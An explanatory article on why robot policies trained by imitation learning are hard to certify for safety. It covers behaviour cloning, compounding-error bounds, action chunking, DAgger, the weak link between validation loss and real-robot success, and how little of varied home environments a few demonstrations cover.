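# Why robot policies learned from demonstrations are hard to certify

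## What is an imitation-learned robot policy, and what would it mean to certify one?

A robot policy is the function that turns what a robot observes into what it does next. In many current robots, this function is a neural network trained by imitation learning. People show the robot a task, usually by steering it through the motions, and a training program adjusts the network until its outputs resemble what the people did. Robots trained this way fold laundry, load dish racks and clear tables. To certify a product, an independent body examines it and states in writing that it meets a set of requirements. Nobody can yet certify an imitation-learned policy the way they would a conventional machine controller, partly because of how the policy is made.

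### The cup-clearing arm

For example, a robot arm beside a table where a person sits might have the job of moving used cups into a tray. Its makers collected 200 demonstrations. Each lasts 20 seconds, and the arm gets a new motion command ten times a second, so each demonstration contains 200 decisions. The training set therefore holds 200 × 200 = 40,000 observation-action pairs, or about 67 minutes of robot motion.

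The arm is invented, but its figures are ordinary. In *Diffusion Policy*, Chi, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained robots on three two-armed tasks with between 162 and 284 demonstrations each. In their block-pushing task, the policy issued commands ten times a second, and a human demonstration lasted 20.3 seconds on average. Park and Levine (2026), in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, say that many studies of the method typically use 50 to 300 demonstrations per task. Allshire, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation*, released a much larger collection of 134,806 recordings across 195 tasks, but that is still only about 690 per task on average.

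The arm can do harm in three ways: striking the person, spilling a hot drink, or breaking a glass. These are hazardous failures, meaning failures that can injure someone or cause serious damage. They are different from failing to finish the job. If the arm stops in mid-air with two cups still on the table, it has failed at its task without hurting anyone. The usual scoring would count a run as a success if the arm put every cup in the tray, even if it spilled tea on someone's wrist along the way.

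Robot policies are usually scored by task success. In one comparison by Allshire and colleagues, the same policy succeeded in 73.5% of trials at throwing bottles into a bin and 2% at turning mugs the right way up. These rates are of little use to a safety engineer because they don't measure whether the robot moves safely. It may swing its arm through the place where somebody's head would be while successfully binning a bottle, yet do nothing dangerous when it fails to turn a mug upright.

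### From demonstrations to frozen weights

Most demonstrations come from teleoperation, in which a person moves a hand controller or a second arm and the robot follows. Some teams instead guide the robot by hand. At each time step, a computer records the observation, typically camera images and joint angles, and the action the person commanded. The equipment limits what ends up in the data. When Chi and colleagues wanted demonstrations of a hand-cranked egg beater, an expert operator failed all ten attempts without force feedback in the controls and succeeded in all ten with it.

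The simplest way to fit a network to such recordings is behaviour cloning, which is ordinary supervised learning: the observation is the input and the demonstrator's action is the correct answer. *Flow-Based Single-Step Completion for Efficient and Expressive Policy Learning* (2025) gives the objective in its standard form, written here with $o$ for the observation:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(o,a)\sim \mathcal{D}}\left[-\log \pi_\theta(a \mid o)\right]$$

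Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of recorded pairs, $\theta$ is the network's weights, and $\pi_\theta(a \mid o)$ is the probability (strictly a density, since motions are continuous) that the policy assigns to the demonstrated action $a$ given observation $o$. The negative logarithm of this probability is lower when the policy makes the demonstrated action more likely. Training lowers its average over all 40,000 pairs.

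A learned policy depends heavily on which distributions of actions the network can represent. If the network outputs one best action with a fixed Gaussian spread around it, minimising the negative log-likelihood is equivalent to minimising the squared distance to the demonstrated action. The best output is then the average of the demonstrated actions. If half of the demonstrators steered left around a wine glass and half steered right, the average path goes through the glass.

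Diffusion policies avoid this by learning to sample from the whole spread of demonstrated actions. During training, random noise is added to a recorded action and the network learns to predict that noise. In use, the policy starts from pure noise and removes it step by step, guided by the current observation, to produce an action. Chi and colleagues found that such a policy will push a block from the left on one run and from the right on another, and keep to its choice within a run. Flow matching achieves a similar result with a different method. *Adaptive Mean Flow for Responsive Closed-Loop Robot Control* (2026) defines it as learning a velocity field that carries samples of noise to samples of data. For a recorded action $a$ and a noise sample $e$, the network learns to output the direction $a - e$ at points between them, and the policy follows those directions from noise to action. According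 to Park and Levine, diffusion and flow matching are now the most popular forms of behaviour cloning. Both start from a random draw, so the same scene can produce different motions on different runs.

These policies usually output an action chunk, a short sequence of actions that the robot carries out before responding to new observations. The two-armed policies of Allshire and colleagues take in three camera images and 14 joint readings and output 30 joint targets, which cover one second of motion. In the cup-clearing example, each command counts as one decision, even if the network computes several at once.

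A vision-language-action policy adds general knowledge and a way to give instructions. It starts from a model trained on images and text from the web, and further training teaches it to output motions. In *π0*, Black, Brown and colleagues (2024) at Physical Intelligence built one by joining a vision-language model of 3 billion parameters to a component of 300 million that produces the actions by flow matching. They trained it on about 10,000 hours of robot data and then fine-tuned it for particular jobs, such as clearing a table, where the robot had to tell rubbish from dishes among objects new to it. (*π0.7* (2026) is a later model in the same line.) Tracing a motion of such a robot back to its cause means considering the web data as well as the demonstrations.

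When training ends, the engineers freeze the weights. This helps a certifier, because two people can test the policy and know that they tested the same thing. But Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI* that new candidate weights require validation before release, so the policy has to be assessed again after every retraining. Even while the weights are frozen, what the arm does next depends on what its cameras show.

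### What a conventional controller comes with

If a conventional controller moved the arm instead, its designers would start with written requirements, for instance that the gripper travels no faster than 0.25 metres a second while anyone is within a metre of it. They would also have a plant model, a set of equations that predict how the arm (the "plant", or thing under control) moves when the motors push. A reviewer could find the line in their code that enforces the speed limit and the test that exercises that line.

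A reviewer can calculate the arm's stopping distance from its speed, response time and braking rate, and anyone who doubts the result can measure the brakes. For example, an arm moving at 0.25 metres per second might respond to a stop signal within 0.1 seconds and then brake at 1 metre per second squared. It would travel at most 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025 metres before braking and 0.25² / (2 × 1) ≈ 0.031 metres while braking, so it would stop in under six centimetres.

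In the cloned policy, no particular weights set the speed limit. If the arm slows down near the person, it does so because the demonstrators slowed down and the network learned the pattern, and nobody can identify the conditions in which that pattern would stop holding. A plant model is also hard to obtain. Ahmed, Akash and Begum (2026), in *To Do or Not to Do*, observe that most control-theoretic approaches to safety assume known dynamics, and that the small, noisy sets of demonstrations collected in the field are a poor basis for estimating the dynamics of a robot and its surroundings.

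The comparison is somewhat too favorable to the conventional controller. If that controller had to find cups with a camera, it would need a vision component, and its requirements would be hard to trace through that component. Conventional controllers are easiest to certify where engineers can fix the surroundings in advance, which they can't do when a person is at the table.

### What the demonstrations leave out

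Gao and colleagues describe a task as a goal together with constraints on reaching it. Demonstrations convey the goal fairly well, but they convey constraints only through examples, which leave many possible constraints open. The arm never touches the person in any of the 200 recordings. The demonstrators may have followed the rule "never touch the person", or they may have kept to the right half of the table while the person always sat on the left, or they may have followed no rule and nobody happened to reach for a cup. All three explanations fit the recorded actions equally well, so the training objective gives no reason to prefer the rule against touching the person.

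The objective also does not weight errors by the harm they cause. Suppose a hand comes near the gripper in five of the demonstrations, for one second each time. Those moments supply 50 of the 40,000 pairs, or 0.125%. A given loss on one of those pairs counts as much as the same loss on a pair recorded over an empty corner of the table.

Recorded failures might supply the missing information, but Ahmed and Begum (2026) point out in *TAIL-Safe* that failed demonstrations may be unavailable because they are unsafe to produce. For example, it would be unsafe to mark out the boundary by repeatedly pouring hot tea on a volunteer.

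Someone therefore has to write the rules down separately, which is hard. Ahmed, Akash and Begum give the example of a robot that carries a jar of liquid. A spill is a serious danger in the home of an older adult and may matter much less in a factory. The motion is the same in both places, so a recording of it doesn't show which rule applies. Even the obvious rule, that the arm must not strike the person, needs work before anyone can check it. Someone has to decide whether a brush against a sleeve counts and how much force makes a touch a strike. The rule also refers to a person, but the policy's inputs are pixels and joint angles, none of which directly represents a person.

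A certifier also cannot list everything the robot may do by reading through the demonstrations. Chi and colleagues moved a block after their robot had finished pushing it into position and was heading to its resting place. The robot turned back and pushed the block into position again, which no demonstrator had shown it. This is a welcome engineering result, but it is a problem for a certifier because the behaviour happened to be good without anyone having specified or recorded it.

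### What certifying would mean

*Conformity assessment*, an overview from the international standards body ISO, defines certification as written assurance from an independent body that a product, process, service or system meets specific requirements. The requirements come from standards, regulations, contracts or similar documents. Without stated requirements, a robot cannot be certified, however good it is.

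Certification relies largely on two activities that people often confuse. Verification confirms, with objective evidence, that a product fulfils its specified requirements, while validation confirms that it fulfils the requirements of a particular intended use. SEBoK, a systems-engineering reference work, summarises verification as "The system was built right" (*Verification (glossary)*) and validation as "The right system was built" (*Validation (glossary)*). For the cup-clearing arm, verification would include measuring whether it stops within the specified six centimetres. Validation would involve determining whether an arm that meets this and every other listed requirement leaves people unhurt at real tables.

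A mathematical certificate, by contrast, is a proof or checkable condition showing that a stated property holds under stated assumptions. Its value depends on what those are. Ahmed, Akash and Begum offer what they call an execution guarantee. They identify a region of states around the demonstrations from which the policy should reach its best attainable success rate, and add a controller that keeps the robot inside that region. On a real robot in an uncluttered scene, this raised one policy's success rate from 55–62% to 85–87%. The guaranteed property is task success at the policy's own best level, assuming, among other things, that nothing hides the goal unless it did so in the demonstrations. A proof of this property would not show that the arm never hits anyone, and no certification body would have to accept it as proof of that.

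The document that ties such pieces together is the safety case. ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), guidance from the UK Ministry of Defence, defines it as a structured argument, backed by a body of evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. The definition leaves open what the evidence must be. For the cup-clearing arm a certifier could ask for five kinds:

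1. A specification, precise enough to check, of what the arm must do, what it must never do, and at which tables. The demonstrations do not contain one, so people have to write it.
2. A proof that the policy keeps to the specification. This needs the specification, and also a trustworthy description of how cups, tea and people respond to the arm.
3. Test statistics: run the frozen policy many times and count the hazardous failures. This needs no understanding of the weights, which is its great attraction. Chi and colleagues ran 20 trials on each of their two-armed tasks, enough to see that a policy succeeds about three times in four and nowhere near enough to say anything about an injury that happens once in thousands of runs.
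4. A record of use, in the form of hours in service and a log of what went wrong. It speaks for the weights that were in service and the places where the robot worked, and its weight as evidence drops when either changes.
5. Properties of the surrounding machine, such as weak motors, padding, a speed limit in the drive electronics or a protective stop. When the robots of Chi and colleagues folded shirts, with both grippers working close together, a separate controller between the policy and the motors handled collision avoidance, and the team found it especially important.

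Evidence about the surrounding machine has an advantage over other evidence because it holds whichever network issues the commands. A stopping distance of six centimetres, for example, stays the same when the network changes. But this evidence covers only some of the hazards. A hard stop may keep the robot from hitting a person, but it may also cause a spill if the gripper is holding a full cup of tea.

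## Why does accuracy on the demonstrations not show that the robot will behave safely?

The easiest way to test a cloned policy is to run it on demonstrations kept out of training and compare its outputs with the demonstrator's actions. Developers report the average mismatch as the validation loss. In most of machine learning, a low validation loss is a good reason to trust a network on new data. An image classifier that labels 99.9% of unseen photographs correctly will do about as well on further photographs from the same source, because its answer to one photograph does not affect which photograph comes next.

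A robot's actions affect what it sees next. Every frame in a held-out recording shows a situation that a competent person steered the arm into. Once the policy is in control, its own actions lead it into situations where the validation loss doesn't measure its performance.

### How a small error grows

Suppose the cup-clearing arm is reaching for a cup, and at decision 40 the policy commands a point one centimetre too far to the left. At decision 41 the camera shows the gripper in a position where no demonstrator put it. The network is a little less accurate on unfamiliar images, so the gripper drifts to two centimetres off, and the next image is even less familiar. By decision 60 the fingers push the cup over instead of closing around it. This process is called compounding error, and it can cause a failure even when each individual error is small.

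Suppose the policy has a 0.1% chance of a wrong action at each decision, measured on held-out demonstrations. If errors are independent, the probability that a run of 200 decisions has no errors is 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.82, so about 18% of runs contain at least one. The average is 0.2 errors per run. If the arm always gets back on course by the next decision, an error does no further damage.

It may not be back on course. Give each decision a cost between 0 and 1, for instance 1 whenever the gripper is within five centimetres of the person. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved a worst-case bound on the total, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate as

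$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$$

where $J(\pi)$ is the policy's expected cost over a run, $J(\pi^*)$ is the demonstrator's, $T$ is the number of decisions and $\epsilon$ is the error rate on the demonstrator's situations. For the arm, the added cost is up to 200² × 0.001 = 40, out of a possible 200.

The square comes from the worst case, in which the errors happen at the start of the run. An average error rate of 0.1% over 200 decisions could mean a 20% error rate on the first decision and none afterwards. If an error on the first decision makes all 200 decisions count as wrong, the expected number of wrong decisions is 0.2 × 200 = 40. If the errors are spread evenly and the robot still cannot recover, the expected number is about 19.

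Ross and colleagues also give a smaller bound, $uT\epsilon$. Here $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the remaining cost if the demonstrator takes over straight afterwards, and $\epsilon$ has to be the error rate in the situations the policy itself reaches. With $u = 1$, the bound on the arm's added cost is 0.2. So the same score on the demonstrations is compatible with an added cost of 0.2 or of 40, depending on how easily mistakes can be corrected. A demonstrator can steer a gripper back to the cup, but hazardous failures, such as spilling hot tea on someone's wrist, tend to be harder to correct.

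### Does a longer run have to be worse?

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that much of the dependence on the squared horizon disappears if training minimises the negative log-likelihood, the loss given earlier for the standard method. For years, people had considered this dependence a basic weakness of behaviour cloning.

Their argument compares whole runs. Start the policy and a deterministic demonstrator from the same scene. Until the first decision on which they differ, they are in identical situations. The chance that they differ somewhere is therefore the same whether one counts along the demonstrator's runs or the policy's, and there is no change of situations left to pay for. A run that contains a difference loses at most $R$, the largest total payoff a run can earn. With $J$ now standing for payoff, this gives

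$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

for $n$ demonstrations, a set $\Pi$ of candidate policies that includes the demonstrator's own, and a probability $\delta$ that the guarantee fails. If a harmless run earns 1 and a harmful one earns 0, then $R = 1$ and the length of the run drops out. If the payoff accrues at every decision, the loss grows in proportion to length, which is still much better than the square. In tests on a simulated walker and an Atari game, with the payoff scaled so that length alone could not change it, Foster and colleagues found that longer runs made the cloned policy no worse.

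This result is encouraging about learning but does little to help a certifier. With only a million candidate policies, 200 demonstrations and $\delta$ = 5%, the bound allows the chance of a harmless run to fall by 8 × 17.5 / 200 = 0.70. Reducing that to one in ten thousand takes 1.4 million demonstrations, and a neural network can represent vastly more than a million policies. The real policy may be far better than its bound, but showing that requires other evidence.

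The guarantee also depends on its assumptions. Foster and colleagues prove a slower rate for demonstrators who are not deterministic, such as one who sometimes goes left around the glass and sometimes right. When the payoff accrues at every decision, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with the square of the run's length. The candidate set also has to contain the demonstrator's policy, and it doesn't if the person acted on something the cameras missed.

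### Why continuous motions are harder

A "0.1% chance of a wrong action" makes sense when the actions are words or chess moves, but a joint angle is continuous. A network that outputs 0.413 radians where the demonstrator commanded 0.412 counts as wrong at that decision, and at practically every other one. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) raise this objection to the earlier theory in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*. With enough data, a learner can make its average distance from the demonstrator's action arbitrarily small and still never match the action exactly, so it cannot achieve the strong kind of agreement that Foster and colleagues rely on when the demonstrator is deterministic and the actions are continuous.

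The natural measure of error is the distance between the robot's actions and the demonstrator's, but small distances can grow exponentially. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that this can happen even in systems where the effect of any disturbance dies away exponentially, both when the system is left alone and when the demonstrator is in control. Their result covers every smooth policy that is deterministic or adds random noise of the same kind in every situation. For some such systems, the error in use is at least a constant times $1.05^H$ times the achievable error on the demonstrations, up to a ceiling, where $H$ is the number of decisions. For 200 decisions, the factor $1.05^H$ is about 17,000.

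The core of the proof is a pair of systems that the learner can't tell apart. Here is one instance of their construction. The state has two coordinates, $x$ and $y$, and the action adds directly to $x$:

- in system 1, the next $x$ is $1.5x + 0.75y$ plus the action;
- in system 2, the next $x$ is $-0.875x + 0.75y$ plus the action.

The demonstrations start with $x = 0$. In both systems the demonstrator cancels the push from $y$ with an action of $-0.75y$, so $x$ stays at zero and the recordings look the same. A policy that fits them must also output $-0.75y$ when $x$ is zero. Near zero, a smooth policy adds some multiple $ax$ to this action, but the recordings don't determine $a$ because they never show what to do when $x$ is not zero. At each decision, $x$ is multiplied by $1.5 + a$ in system 1 and by $a - 0.875$ in system 2. These factors differ by 2.375, so whatever $a$ is, at least one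 of them has an absolute value of at least 1.1875. At that rate, a deviation of one millimetre grows to more than three centimetres after 20 decisions, which take the arm two seconds.

A policy that did nothing would be safe in both systems. In system 1, $x$ also feeds back into $y$ in a way that limits $x$, and copying the demonstrator removes this limiting effect. The full proof adds a region where the demonstrator follows a curve that the learner can only approximate from $n$ examples, and the approximation error causes the first small disturbance in $x$.

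The theorem shows that such systems exist, and leaves open how closely a table with cups on it resembles one. It also has exceptions, and current robot policies use some of them. If the unknown is only whether the system pushes left or right, a policy that corrects left on one step and right on the next will cancel the deviation whichever it is. An action chunk permits this sort of timed sequence. A policy can also choose between the two corrections at random, with the size of the random push depending on the situation, as a diffusion policy can. In a simulation of their hard system, Simchowitz and colleagues found that a diffusion policy deviated less than plain behaviour cloning, and less again with chunks. (Pure random noise beat every learned policy, since the system settles by itself.)

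The random strategy improves the average result but can still be unsafe. In the simplified example, each coin flip has an even chance of cancelling the deviation and otherwise makes it more than twice as large. Most runs are therefore fine, but a few go very wrong, and those are the runs a certifier worries about.

Plain behaviour cloning avoids exponential growth in error if the demonstrator's states vary smoothly in every direction around the usual path. But if the system is unstable when left alone, any policy that learns only from the demonstrations, however elaborate, will have exponential growth in error in the worst case.

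### What the remedies assume

Most robots that learn from demonstrations already limit compounding errors by executing actions in chunks, which are sequences the policy predicts all at once. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) explains why this works. The policy doesn't use the cameras while the arm runs through a chunk, so a small displacement can't lead to further wrong commands during that time. If the arm and its surroundings damp disturbances on their own, the displacement shrinks before the policy uses the cameras again. Zhang and colleagues prove that the total deviation is then at most a constant times the error on the demonstrations, however long the task is. The robot has to execute the chunk to get this benefit. In the theory, predicting thirty actions and executing only one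 doesn't help.

The damping condition matters in practice. Zhang and colleagues found that executing longer chunks of actions raised success on a simulated tool-hanging task, but chunking ruined performance on a simulated running robot, which doesn't settle by itself. Robot arms mostly settle because a low-level controller drives the joints to each commanded position. But that controller steadies only the gripper, not the objects it handles, so a cup tipped past its balance point keeps falling.

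Chunks also slow the robot's reactions. An arm that moves at 0.25 metres a second and executes a one-second chunk in full travels 25 centimetres before the policy responds to anything new, such as a hand. The conventional controller described earlier stopped in under six centimetres. An engineer who lengthens the chunks to reduce compounding error therefore needs something other than the policy to react to people.

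*Provable Guarantees for Generative Behavior Cloning* (Block, Jadbabaie and colleagues, 2023) describes a policy that outputs small feedback controllers, which pull the robot back towards the intended path. The bound on the chance of straying from the demonstrator's behaviour by a given distance then grows only in proportion to the length of the run. In a simulated two-dimensional quadrotor, a policy trained on one demonstration with these additions beat one trained on ten without them. The proof assumes that the generative model fits the demonstrator's choices closely, that noise is added to the observations both in training and in use, and that somebody can supply a stabilising controller around every demonstration. Engineers routinely build such a controller for an arm's own joints, but one that accounts for tea and people would need a model of the surroundings, which imitation learning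 was supposed to make unnecessary.

When the system doesn't settle by itself, the data have to change. Zhang and colleagues add random noise to each of the demonstrator's commands before the robot executes it, but they record the original command, so the data show how to recover from small displacements. Recording the original command is essential, because policies trained on the noisy commands failed badly in their simulations. The data must also include some undisturbed runs, because a policy trained only on disturbed ones drifts from the intended path. They prove that with an equal mix of the two, deviation grows at most in proportion to the length of the run, provided the demonstrator recovers from disturbances and the dynamics are smooth.

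This is practical because the team collects all the data once, before any learned policy moves the robot. But the experiments used simulated bodies, with trained networks as the demonstrators, and contact between a gripper and a glass is hardly smooth. For safety, a team would probably also record the recoveries with cold water and an empty chair, so the data would include no recoveries with a person present.

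In the oldest remedy, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), Ross and colleagues train a policy on ordinary demonstrations and let it act. They then ask the demonstrator for the right action in every state the policy visited, add the answers to the data and train again. After enough rounds, one of the resulting policies has an added cost of about $uT\epsilon$ plus a constant, with $\epsilon$ now measured on the states that the learned policies reach. As long as mistakes are recoverable, the added cost therefore grows with the length of the run rather than with its square.

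DAgger comes closest to fixing the fault in the evidence, since it measures accuracy in the situations the learner itself reaches. But someone must run an unproven policy to reach them, and Ross and colleagues note that the first few policies may make many more mistakes than later ones. They suggest letting the expert choose some of the actions at first, which helps, but the useful corrections come when the learner is in control. Their guarantee with limited data also needs a number of rounds that grows with the square of the run's length. For the arm, that is 40,000 rounds before any constants, although teams use far fewer in practice. Foster and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, consulting the demonstrator during training can't improve on their rate across all problems, but they say it probably helps in practice for reasons that theory doesn't yet explain.

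### How well does validation loss predict success on a real arm?

On a system designed to be difficult, Simchowitz and colleagues saw validation loss fall throughout a training run while the policy's deviation in use rose. Cowling (2026), in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, tested the relation between validation loss and performance on a real robot, a low-cost arm that picks a green ball from between two red ones and drops it in a basket.

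He trained four kinds of policy on 12 to 200 demonstrations: ACT, which predicts chunks of actions by direct regression; Chi and colleagues' Diffusion Policy; and two vision-language-action models, SmolVLA and π0.5. He then scored 82 trained networks on 25 held-out demonstrations and compared the scores with the results of 930 real rollouts. Because the four kinds have different training losses, he also measured action error, the average distance between a policy's actions and the demonstrator's. If action error predicted success, the rank correlations below would be close to −1.

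| Policy | Correlation of action error with success | Correlation expected from the number of demonstrations alone | Correlation among networks trained on the same demonstrations | Rollouts in which the arm never started |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | −0.88 | −0.89 | +0.28 | 0% |
| π0.5 | −0.55 | −0.50 | −0.22 | 0% |
| SmolVLA | −0.68 | −0.62 | −0.08 | 47% |
| Diffusion Policy, idle start removed | −0.48 | −0.48 | +0.11 | 9% |
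| Diffusion Policy, full recordings | −0.23 | −0.34 | −0.16 | 96% |

More demonstrations lower the action error and raise the success rate, so the two are correlated, but knowing the error does not improve a prediction of success based on the number of demonstrations alone. Among networks trained on the same data, the correlation is indistinguishable from chance. Across policies at 200 demonstrations, higher error went with higher success (a correlation of +0.90). Diffusion Policy trained on the full recordings had the lowest error in the study and succeeded in only 3 of 110 rollouts. Some of this reversal comes from scoring the policies over chunks of different lengths. But SmolVLA and π0.5, which Cowling scored over the same length, had nearly equal errors at 200 demonstrations (4.98 and 5.11) and success rates of 38% and 73%.

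Most of the gap between accuracy on the demonstrations and performance on the robot comes from one failure, in which the arm never leaves its rest position. Held-out demonstrations can't contain this failure, because every demonstrator moved. The recordings also begin with a moment of stillness before the person acts, and a policy that never moves gets a perfect score on those frames. When Cowling cut the idle start from the training data, Diffusion Policy's success in matched comparisons rose from 2 of 40 rollouts to 34 of 70, but the validation scores did not predict this improvement. Among the rollouts in which SmolVLA did start moving, action error predicted success well (correlation −0.81).

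The loss was an unreliable guide even to training. For Diffusion Policy and SmolVLA, it rose two- to five-fold on the held-out demonstrations while their action error stayed level or fell, by up to 29%. Their loss measures how well the network removes noise at every noise level rather than the quality of the final action.

This study, by a single author, covers one task on one arm. Most networks got only ten rollouts, so each success rate is uncertain by about 15 percentage points, and the room was dimmer during the tests than during the demonstrations. The study also counted successes rather than hazards, and an arm can fail a task without endangering anyone, for example by never moving. The reason for the mismatch still applies to the cup-clearing arm. Held-out demonstrations leave out whatever the demonstrators never did, including continuing towards a cup after the person has picked it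 up.

Measuring error on held-out demonstrations is still useful. Cowling recommends using action error to decide when to stop training and to catch broken training runs. The guarantees of Zhang and Block also use this error, limiting the robot's deviation from the demonstrator to some multiple of it. These guarantees depend on other conditions, such as damping and starting scenes like those in the demonstrations, which need separate evidence. Even when those conditions hold, the robot is only guaranteed to stay close to the demonstrator's behaviour, which is safe only if that behaviour was safe in that situation.

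An average also hides large errors in the rare moments that matter most. If the cup-clearing team holds out 25 demonstrations, it has 5,000 decisions to score. At the rate assumed earlier, a hand is near the gripper in about six of those decisions. If the policy's error on those six were ten times its usual error, the average would rise by roughly 1%. Cowling's SmolVLA networks differed from one another by about that much when only the random seed changed.

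## How much of a variable environment can a few demonstrations cover?

Held-out demonstrations usually come from the same table as the training demonstrations, so testing on them doesn't show how the policy behaves at a different one. Someone who buys a cup-clearing arm will put it in a kitchen its makers never saw, where the cups may be glass, a low lamp may glare into the camera, and the person at the table may be holding a toddler.

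In a structured environment, such as a factory cell, engineers fix most conditions in advance. A clamp holds each part in the same position, and the lighting stays the same. Homes are unstructured, with objects, layout, lighting, surfaces and people that vary between homes and from hour to hour in one room.

A certifier needs an operational domain, the range of places, objects, people and conditions in which the maker claims the robot is safe. "Any kitchen table" is impossible to check because it doesn't specify which differences between kitchens matter. Even a single cup can stand in infinitely many positions, which *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) identifies as what makes grasping hard at scale. Gao and colleagues add that tasks, places and robot bodies can all change at once, which makes it hard to tell what the robot has to adapt to.

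### Counting the combinations

Suppose an engineer tries to write the list anyway and picks ten factors: the cup's material, its position, how full it is, the clutter around it, the tablecloth, the lamp, the daylight, the camera's height, where the person sits and how much the person moves. With three levels for each factor, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations. If each of the 200 demonstrations showed a different combination, they would cover 200 / 59,049 ≈ 0.34% of them.

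A real data set would probably cover fewer combinations, because the tablecloth, lamp, camera and several other factors stay the same during one afternoon at one table. If seven of the ten factors never change, the data set can include at most 3³ = 27 combinations, or 0.05% of the total, no matter how many demonstrations the team records.

The count overstates the problem, though, if failures depend on only two or three factors at a time. The ten factors give 405 possible pairs of levels, and each demonstration shows 45 of them. If the team set every factor at random for each recording, 200 demonstrations would almost certainly show every pair and about 99.9% of the three-way combinations. A team that deliberately varies its recordings can cover much of its own list.

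But the list may leave out a factor that affects the network's behaviour. The engineer's ten factors, for example, don't include the colour of other objects. Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues (2024), in *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?*, tested a diffusion policy that had learned to pour ice from a red cup into a sink, with nothing else on the table. It succeeded in 38 of 50 runs when they added objects of other colours, but in only 4 of 50 when another red object was in view. They had expected red to cause trouble, but they could not explain why, in simulation, recolouring a can and the floor badly hurt one policy while recolouring a cube hardly affected another.

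### Do networks fill in the gaps?

Networks can interpolate between the conditions in their demonstrations, so a policy that has seen a bright lamp and a dim one will probably cope with one in between. Policies must do this to some extent, since a robot never receives exactly the same camera image twice and many cloned policies work, but how far they can interpolate is an empirical question.

The best evidence for interpolation comes from *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Lin et al., 2024). Lin and colleagues collected over 40,000 demonstrations with hand-held grippers and ran more than 15,000 rollouts on real robots. For two tasks, pouring water into a mug and placing a computer mouse on its mat, they recorded 120 demonstrations in each of 32 environments, with a different object in each. They trained diffusion policies on subsets of this data and tested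 them in eight new environments with new objects.

Scores in new places kept improving with more environments, but more demonstrations in the same environments soon stopped helping. Scores levelled off at about 50 demonstrations per environment, whether there were 8, 16 or 32 environments. With 32 environments, policies for four tasks succeeded in 85% to 92.5% of runs in new places. Four people recorded the data for two of those tasks in one afternoon.

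For a cup-clearing robot, collecting 200 demonstrations at one table is mostly wasted effort. At 50 per kitchen, the same 200 would cover four kitchens. Covering 32 kitchens would take 1,600 demonstrations, or about nine hours of robot motion.

Getting from 90% to a level a certifier would accept takes many more environments. Lin and colleagues found that the shortfall from a perfect score shrinks roughly as a power of the number of environments. For the mouse task, their formula predicts a score of about 0.93 with 32 environments and 0.99 with 1,191. At the rate implied by those two points, each tenfold cut in the shortfall takes about 80 times as many environments, so a score of 0.999 would take nearly 100,000. Lin and colleagues did not test even the 0.99 prediction, and their scores give points for completed steps rather than for avoiding harm.

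### What happens when one thing changes

Lin and colleagues let everything vary at once, as it does in real kitchens. Simulated benchmarks can change one factor at a time, which helps show where interpolation works. Many build on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks on which developers of vision-language-action policies commonly report success rates. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that LIBERO's test tasks are the training tasks with the objects moved by amounts too small to notice, so a policy can score over 90% by memorising the motions.

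*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) made larger changes to these tasks and tested ten policies, including π0 and the open model OpenVLA-OFT. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (Wang, Rao and colleagues, 2026) ran the same benchmark on newer policies, including π0.5 (the successor to π0) and NVIDIA's GR00T-N1.7. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| What changed | π0 | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 | GR00T-N1.7 |
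|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.2 | 97.1 | 96.5 | 97.9 |
| Camera position | 15.8 | 59.7 | 70.6 | 64.4 |
| Arm's starting pose | 6.6 | 37.2 | 75.1 | 38.4 |
| Object layout | 70.4 | 77.1 | 86.5 | 74.9 |
| Wording of the instruction | 61.0 | 81.5 | 86.0 | 83.9 |
| Background | 78.5 | 92.4 | 95.8 | 93.7 |
| Lighting | 79.6 | 85.8 | 96.8 | 94.9 |

Most of these policies perform well under new lighting and backgrounds but much less well with a moved camera or a different starting pose. Wang and colleagues suggest that this is because moving the camera changes how positions in the image relate to positions in the room. The robot then needs a different motion for the same pixels, whereas repainting a wall doesn't change the correct motion. In *RoboLab*'s (2026) simulated tests, policies succeeded in 90–100% of runs under large changes in lighting, but success often depended on the wrist camera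 staying close to its usual position.

A policy's score on unchanged tasks is a poor guide to how well it handles changes. The six policies that Wang and colleagues tested scored within 1.6 percentage points of each other on the unchanged tasks, but their averages under physical and visual changes ranged from 70.7% to 85.3%. The policy that scored best on the unchanged tasks fell to 73.9%.

Newer policies are clearly better. π0.5 handles a new starting pose far better than π0, and *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 96.2% success on the same change for a policy that also predicts how the scene will develop. That policy succeeded 87.8% of the time across the LIBERO-Plus changes, compared with 98.2% on the original tasks. Moved cameras and large scene rearrangements remain a problem for it.

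These averages also depend on which changes the benchmark's designers chose. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 22, including a blurred or partly blocked camera, errors in the measured position of the gripper, and delays between a command and its execution. π0.5's success rate fell from 97% to 62.7%, a much larger drop than the 11 points that Wang and colleagues found. All seven policies fell to between 40% and 63%. Blocking part of the view cut their success rates to a third of the usual level on average.

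A policy can do well under each change to its environment separately and still do badly when the changes are combined. If a moved camera and a dimmer lamp each preserve 80% of the usual success, multiplying the two predicts that 64% will remain when both change. Fei and colleagues tested this kind of prediction on OpenVLA-OFT, with 2,000 trials for each pair of changes, and found that success under pairs was consistently lower than predicted.

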